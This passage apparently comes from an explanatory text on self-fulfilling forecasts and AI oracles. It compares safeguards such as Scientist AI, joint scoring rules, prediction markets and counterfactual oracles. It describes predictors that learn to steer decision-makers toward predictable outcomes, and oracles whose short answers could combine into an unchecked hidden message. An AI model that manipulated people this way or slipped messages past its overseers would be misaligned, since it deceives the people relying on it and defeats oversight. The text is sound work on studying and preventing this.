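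Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to learn the influence map, so they treat each announcement as an intervention, a value that someone sets from outside. The Predictor has to answer questions such as "How likely is a run if the newspaper announces 10%?" They suggest creating small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. Each possible announcement has one correct answer, so the Predictor never has to choose among fixed points.

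The Scaffold then looks for an announcement that matches the Predictor's estimate of what would follow. In the bank example, it would find 10%, 60% and 90%. It has to choose among them by criteria that people have written down and can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. If no announcement matches, it can pick the one with the smallest mismatch.

A Guardrail adds another check by using the Predictor to compare the risk of harm with and without an answer. It withholds the answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm too much. Suppose 15% of similar banks have runs when the newspaper publishes nothing. Announcing a 90% chance of a run would multiply the odds of one by about 50, whereas announcing 10% would lower them.

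This design still aims at stability, but it no longer leaves the choice of fixed point to chance. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C measures how much training can increase that share. The researchers argue that R is small because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards this pattern. They don't measure either number.

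The bound covers harm that requires many coordinated errors, which makes it less relevant to self-fulfilling forecasts. An honest forecast of 90% could start a bank panic without any error. The Guardrail and the Scaffold's criteria provide the protection against that, and both need a definition of harm. The theorem also concerns a single Predictor, so it does not show what happens when several interact. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Predictor as one component of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls.

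#### An answer that leaves nothing to choose

Heitzig proposes a rule for the Scaffold that needs no judgement about harm. The oracle reports a range instead of a single number. The range must be self-consistent, meaning that however readers narrow it and act on the result, the true probability will still lie within the original range. The rule selects the smallest such range, which always exists.

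For a simple question with self-reinforcing forecasts, one end of the range is the probability if the oracle refuses to answer, and the other is the fixed point that repeated corrections would reach from there. This holds only if a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the individual numbers inside it. The crowdfunding website would report "60% to 70%".

This rule removes the predictor's discretion, but the forecast still influences the outcome. In a financial panic where 70% of banks would have runs without any forecast, the rule would produce a range of 70% to 90%. A Scaffold that chose the least harmful fixed point would announce 10% and might end the panic. Heitzig also describes a variant that covers every fixed point, but in an example about a startup it gives a 10% to 90% chance of success, which would be little help to an investor.

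### Competition that cancels the gain from steering

An optimising predictor steers because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* removes this advantage by subtracting a rival's score. If two predictors report p and c, and the true probability is q, the first receives

S(p, q) − S(c, q).

Making the event more predictable raises both scores, so the gain cancels out. The derivative from the earlier sections shows how well this works. If only the first predictor's report affects the event, the derivative of its score becomes

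g′(p)(f(p) − p) + [g(p) − g(c)]f′(p).

The accuracy term is unchanged. In the steering term, the predictor's stake in the event shrinks to the difference between its own stake and its rival's, which is zero when they make the same forecast.

Hudson applies the rule to forecasts about the available actions. In the earlier example, one treatment cures half of all patients and another a quarter, and a forecaster could gain by claiming that the better one cures only 20%. Suppose the doctor instead averages the forecasts of two predictors that both have the correct probabilities. If one reports 20% for the better treatment and the other reports the true 50%, the average is 35%, so the doctor still chooses that treatment. The false forecast has an expected squared loss of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the true one, so the predictor that made it ends up 0.09 behind. If both report 20%, the doctor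 picks the worse treatment and they tie, but either could then gain 0.09 by reporting 50% instead.

Othman and Sandholm proved that, with a single predictor, no symmetric scoring rule (one that does not favour particular outcomes) lets a decision-maker always choose the best action. Hudson proves that two or more predictors make this possible if all of them know the true probabilities. The decision-maker takes the most favourable forecast for each action and chooses the action that looks best on those forecasts. In every equilibrium, the chosen action is the best one, and every predictor's forecast for it is honest. With exactly two predictors, the decision-maker can instead average the forecasts for each action, if the decision-maker's preferences meet a standard condition that anyone maximising expected utility satisfies.

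The predictors may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. A decision-maker who needs those forecasts too can choose at random among several acceptable actions, which gives the predictors a reason to be honest about each one. The random choice never has to include a terrible action.

Hudson also gives an example where performative stability and performative optimality both do badly as targets. An intensive care unit provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is stable, and the optimal forecast is exactly 70%, so the unit withholds extra care and 90% of these patients die. Asking a lone optimising predictor for separate forecasts with and without extra care doesn't help, since it would report a higher risk with the care than without it. Two competing predictors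 would report 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and the unit would provide the care.

#### What the experiments found

Hudson tested the rule in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences used the forecasts to choose actions. Hudson deliberately let the predictors learn during training from how their forecasts affected those choices.

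Predictors trained without a rival became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose briefly and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Competition against a frozen, identical copy reduced manipulation about as much as training without influence did, because the steering term in the derivative vanishes when p = c. Competition between two slightly different versions of the model reduced manipulation faster and further. This shows that competition can undo manipulation in a simple world, but Hudson has not tested the method on real data.

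#### When the rival knows less

The weakest part of the proposal is the assumption that the predictors have the same information. Suppose one of the doctor's predictors has no information and always predicts 50%. Its squared loss is 0.25 whatever happens, so subtracting that loss doesn't change the other predictor's incentives. If the informed predictor falsely predicts that the better treatment cures 20% of patients, the average predictions are 35% for the better treatment and 37.5% for the worse one. The doctor then chooses the worse treatment, and the informed predictor comes out 0.0625 ahead.

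Copies of the same model would have the same knowledge, but if they expected each other to give identical answers, they would always tie and so have no incentive to steer or to be accurate.

Zero-sum scoring can also improve a single public forecast. Suppose the crowdfunding website publishes one predictor's forecast and scores it against the secret forecast of a second predictor, which sees the first forecast and can predict accurately how backers will respond to it. If the first predictor forecasts 100%, the second forecasts 85% and has an expected squared loss 0.0225 lower. At the fixed point, 70%, they tie, so the first predictor will choose that forecast even if it takes its influence into account. In the bank example, it would score equally well with any of the stable forecasts, 10%, 60% or 90%, so competition does not help to choose among them.

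### How market share limits steering

In a prediction market, many traders share the influence over the published forecast. Treutlein and Hudson study a simple version in which each trader i reports a probability pᵢ and has a share wᵢ of the capital. The market publishes the weighted average P, the event happens with probability f(P), and a proper score determines each trader's payment. In equilibrium, trader i's error is at most

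|f(P) − pᵢ| ≤ wᵢ |f′(P) g(pᵢ)/g′(pᵢ)|.

This is the error of a lone optimiser multiplied by the trader's share of the market. The results for the crowdfunding example with traders of equal size are below.

| Traders | Market forecast | Campaigns that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 85% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 75% | 72.5% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 70.1% |

One large trader can still distort the price. Suppose this trader holds 60% of the capital and a crowd of tiny traders holds the rest. The large trader reports 88% and the small ones report 77%, so the published price is 84%, but 77% of campaigns succeed, as the small traders predicted. Readers could ignore the price and follow the small traders, but as Treutlein and Hudson note, these traders would then gain influence and the calculation would no longer apply.

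The result assumes that every trader knows how the public will react, and that nobody outside or inside the market stands to gain from the event except through the market itself. A trader who had bet against the banks elsewhere would have a reason to push up the forecast of a run, however the market scored that forecast. If there are several fixed points, the market also has the same problem as any other stable predictor.

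### How the designs compare

The designs differ more in how they deal with the incentive to steer than in how well they protect people. The table uses the crowdfunding example, where 60% of campaigns succeed without a forecast.

| Design | Forecast and result | What removes the incentive to steer | Who or what picks a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient learner | 70%, then 70% | Training treats outcomes as fixed | Starting point and training details |
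| Counterfactual oracle | 60%, then 65% | Only unread answers earn a reward | Nothing to pick, unless there are other oracles |
| Own forecast replaced by 60% | 65%, then 67.5% | The predictor ignores its real forecast | Whoever chooses the substitute |
| Scientist AI | 70%, then 70% | Training ignores the effects of answers | Audited rules |
| Two competing predictors | 70%, then 70% | The rival's score cancels the gain | Nothing in the score |
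| Market with ten equal traders | 72.2%, then 71.1% | Small shares weaken it | Nothing in the score |

In principle, the counterfactual oracle has the strongest protection against steering, because none of its reward depends on a reader. It also requires the fewest assumptions about the predictor, which can fully model its own influence and still gain no reward by using it. But it gives up accuracy after publication, and it learns slowly because only hidden answers provide feedback. For a question about a single war or election, a 1% chance of hiding the answer would almost never produce any feedback.

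A low-bandwidth oracle, the other design in Armstrong and O'Rourke, limits influence more directly by allowing only answers from a short list that people believe to be safe. This would stop the crowdfunding website from adding a manipulative sentence to its forecast, but not from exaggerating, because the oracle is still rewarded after people have read the answer. Users also cannot safely combine many short answers if the oracle's reward depends on all of them. Two oracles that each give five bits could together send a ten-bit message that nobody has checked.

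Joint scoring is the most useful design when one person must choose among a few clear actions and can find two equally well-informed predictors. It works less well if thousands of people react in their own ways, or if the list of actions leaves out details. In Hudson's example, a diner asks about restaurants but not about individual dishes, so a forecast can still influence which dish they order. None of these designs guarantees a good result for the people affected, and even the honest forecasts in the intensive care example help patients only because the staff want to save them.

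### Influence that people choose for its results

Schools forecast which pupils will drop out so that they can change the outcome. From this point of view, people should decide what they want a forecast's influence to achieve and use it openly, rather than ignore it.

Kim and Perdomo offer a way to do this without fixing the goal in advance. Their performative omnipredictor estimates how likely an outcome is for each person under each possible decision. A decision-maker can then supply any loss function from a large collection, which may include losses with opposite goals. A simple calculation finds a decision rule that does nearly as well on that loss as the best rule in a chosen class.

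A perfect model of how people respond could do this, but it might be impossibly complex. Kim and Perdomo prove that a much simpler predictor is enough. Its size depends on the complexity of the losses and decision rules, the number of possible decisions and the precision required, but not on the complexity of the world.

The hospital in the radiotherapy example would need four survival rates. With or without treatment, 60% of patients with slow tumours live for six months. For fast tumours, the rate is 40% with treatment and 20% without. Suppose the hospital counts each death as a loss of 1 and the side effects of each course of treatment as a loss of 0.1. For fast tumours, the expected loss is 0.7 with treatment and 0.8 without, so these patients get radiotherapy. For slow tumours, it is 0.5 with treatment and 0.4 without, so these patients don't. The hospital would then treat exactly the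 patients who benefit, which neither a stable forecast nor an optimal one achieved.

#### Changing who succeeds

Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, use influence to reduce inequality between groups. They start from a well-known conflict between definitions of fairness. Suppose a firm wants to hire the same share of each of two groups. It also wants the people it hires to be equally productive in both groups, and the same for the people it rejects. It can meet all these conditions only if the two groups are equally productive overall, so it can't if 60% of one group and 40% of the other are productive.

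Researchers usually respond by relaxing one of the conditions. Somerstep and colleagues propose changing the productivity rates instead. In their model, workers decide whether to improve their skills based on the wage, their chance of being hired and the cost of training, which can be higher for one group. As new workers replace old ones, the workforce adapts to the firm's hiring policy. Somerstep and colleagues show that a firm with enough flexibility can choose a policy that treats the groups equally by the usual definitions and eventually makes them equally productive, which removes the conflict between the conditions.

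A stable policy, by contrast, would keep the unfair threshold from the earlier example of job and university applicants. However, the hiring study shows only that such a policy can exist in models of the labour market, not that a real firm could find it.

#### What open steering requires

Using influence this way requires knowing how people will respond. Kim and Perdomo assume data from randomly assigned decisions, such as a trial of radiotherapy. They also assume that a decision affects a person's outcome but not which people turn up. The hospital's ordinary records, which never show both options side by side, would not be enough. Experiments may be acceptable for a tutoring programme, but they would be reckless for forecasts of bank runs.

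People also have to agree on an objective. If the hospital assigns side effects a loss of 0.3 instead of 0.1, treating fast tumours has an expected loss of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for leaving them untreated, so nobody gets radiotherapy. The hospital's judgement about side effects therefore affects who lives, even though the survival rates with and without treatment haven't changed. An insurer that wanted only to cut costs could use the same predictor to deny treatment to everyone.

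Someone must therefore be accountable for the objective and able to change it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that institutions should respond to performativity through continuous engagement instead of searching for an equilibrium. This is sensible advice for open steering, because people's reactions change and a policy that once helped them may stop helping.

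Having to choose an objective brings back a problem that oracles were supposed to avoid. Hudson and Treutlein note that asking an oracle to choose the better fixed point for humanity raises the same question as aligning an AI agent that acts directly. For example, a loss of 1 − y for graduation is equally low whether a school lowers its standards or its pupils learn more. Hudson raises a related concern that a predictor rewarded for its user's satisfaction might influence what the user wants or is able to report.

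How much harm a badly chosen loss can do depends on what the system can choose from. A hospital that compares two familiar treatments can check the recommendation against a trial, and at worst the loss leads to a treatment that doctors already understand. An oracle that can write any text to millions of readers has far more ways to minimize the loss, and its designers could not test them all beforehand.
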